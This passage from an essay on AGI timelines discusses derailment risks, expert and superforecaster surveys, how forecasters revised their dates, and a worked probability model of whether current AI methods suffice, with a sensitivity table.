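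The 38% chance of avoiding all five possible derailments over twenty years depends on how long AGI takes to arrive, since a war in 2040 can't prevent an AGI that already exists in 2031. If the risk were spread evenly over the twenty years, the chance of avoiding all five for the first five years would be 78%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would reply that these risks rise as AGI approaches, which is plausible for war and regulation.

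Of the essay's estimates, the 16% for running costs has held up worst. The essay predicted that hardware would become at most about 100 times more cost-efficient in 15 years. At 13-fold a year, the price of a given test score falls by more than that in two years, mostly because of better software. Although the essay treated the software's needs as very uncertain, and the cost of matching a test score isn't the cost of doing a person's whole job, the estimate now looks too low. The essay's strict definition of AGI is easier to defend, since much could go wrong between the first AGI and a world in which AI does nearly all work cheaply.

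### What people expect

Surveys of researchers seem at first to show that most think AGI is far away. The best-known result comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research environment. Roughly 20% were students, and 53% were in North America.

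In one question, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, so the figure may describe many fewer than 475 people. The question covered all current AI approaches, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% also thought that neural networks alone would not be enough. The survey dates from before March 2025, when models trained for long reasoning were only months old. Above all, the question was about a method and had no deadline, so the answers are not forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

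Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a newer panel, surveyed in April and May 2026. AGI here means a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

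These answers imply roughly a one-in-three chance by 2046. Interpolating between the 2039 and 2050 dates gives about 41%, and multiplying that by 0.8 gives about 33%. This estimate is approximate because the medians come from different people's answers.

Progress has so far tended to be faster than the panel expected. The experts' median forecast for METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% was 2030, but models would reach it in about autumn 2026 if the recent trend continued.

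Progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Ten months later, OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Spreading the 60% evenly over the period would have given about a 5% chance of success that soon. One early success doesn't prove the experts wrong, but it is a reason to move their AGI dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, forecast progress that was too fast. It estimates that real progress has been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

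Individual forecasters have also moved their dates in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares dates from researchers who have published more than one forecast. Most of those who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, but everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The same pattern appeared on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Its median forecast for AGI was February 2033 on 4 September 2026, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

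The heads of AI companies tend to give the earliest dates. Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. In November, Digg reported that Shane Legg, his co-founder at DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg's term suggests a lower standard than Hassabis's Einstein Test, so the two forecasts are not directly comparable. Both men see unreleased models, which gives them an advantage in forecasting, but their company benefits when investors and recruits believe that AGI is near.

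### Doubting scaling while expecting AGI

A researcher can think that current methods will fail and still expect AGI by 2046, because somebody may find better methods in time. Let q be the probability that current methods are sufficient. Let F₁ be the chance of AGI by 2046 if they are, and F₂ the chance if they are not. Then

P = qF₁ + (1 − q)F₂

F₁, the probability of AGI within twenty years if current methods are sufficient, can be below 1 because those methods might cost too much or take too long. Suppose a sceptic gives current methods a 30% chance of being sufficient, sets F₁ at 0.9, and sets F₂, the probability if they are insufficient, at 0.4. The overall probability of AGI within twenty years is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.27 + 0.28, or 55%. Slightly more than half of that comes from the case in which current methods are insufficient.

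| What changes | q | F₁ | F₂ | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 55% |
| Stronger doubt about current methods | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 45% |
| More confidence in current methods | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 75% |
| Compute becomes much harder to expand | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 43% |
| Missing methods are very hard to find | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 34% |
| AI greatly speeds up the search for them | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 76% |

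From the starting case, changing F₂ by ten percentage points moves the forecast by seven points, while the same change in q moves it by five and in F₁ by three. So the more someone doubts current methods, the more their forecast should depend on how quickly researchers can find new ones, which the AAAI question didn't ask about. The survey's 76% is the share of respondents who thought success unlikely, and they could have meant a chance of 40% or of 1%, so it can't be used as a value of 1 − q.

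Hassabis combines the two views. He thinks one or two big ideas may be missing, yet expects AGI within three years, which makes sense if he expects researchers to find them soon. Someone who expects research to go no faster than in the past might instead use a base rate for F₂. Using Laplace's 22% gives a forecast of 42%, and using Davidson's 5% gives about 31%.

The value of q also depends on what counts as a current method, but the forecast should not. Suppose the sceptic's 30% refers to the 2026 recipe. Of the other 70%, suppose 50 points are cases where a new kind of network trained by gradient descent would be enough, with a 50% chance of AGI by 2046, and 20 points are cases that need something else entirely, with a 15% chance. If "current methods" is widened to include new kinds of network trained by gradient descent, the sceptic's doubt about them falls from 70% to 20%. Then q is 0.8,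 F₁ is 0.65 and F₂ is 0.15, and the total is still 55%.
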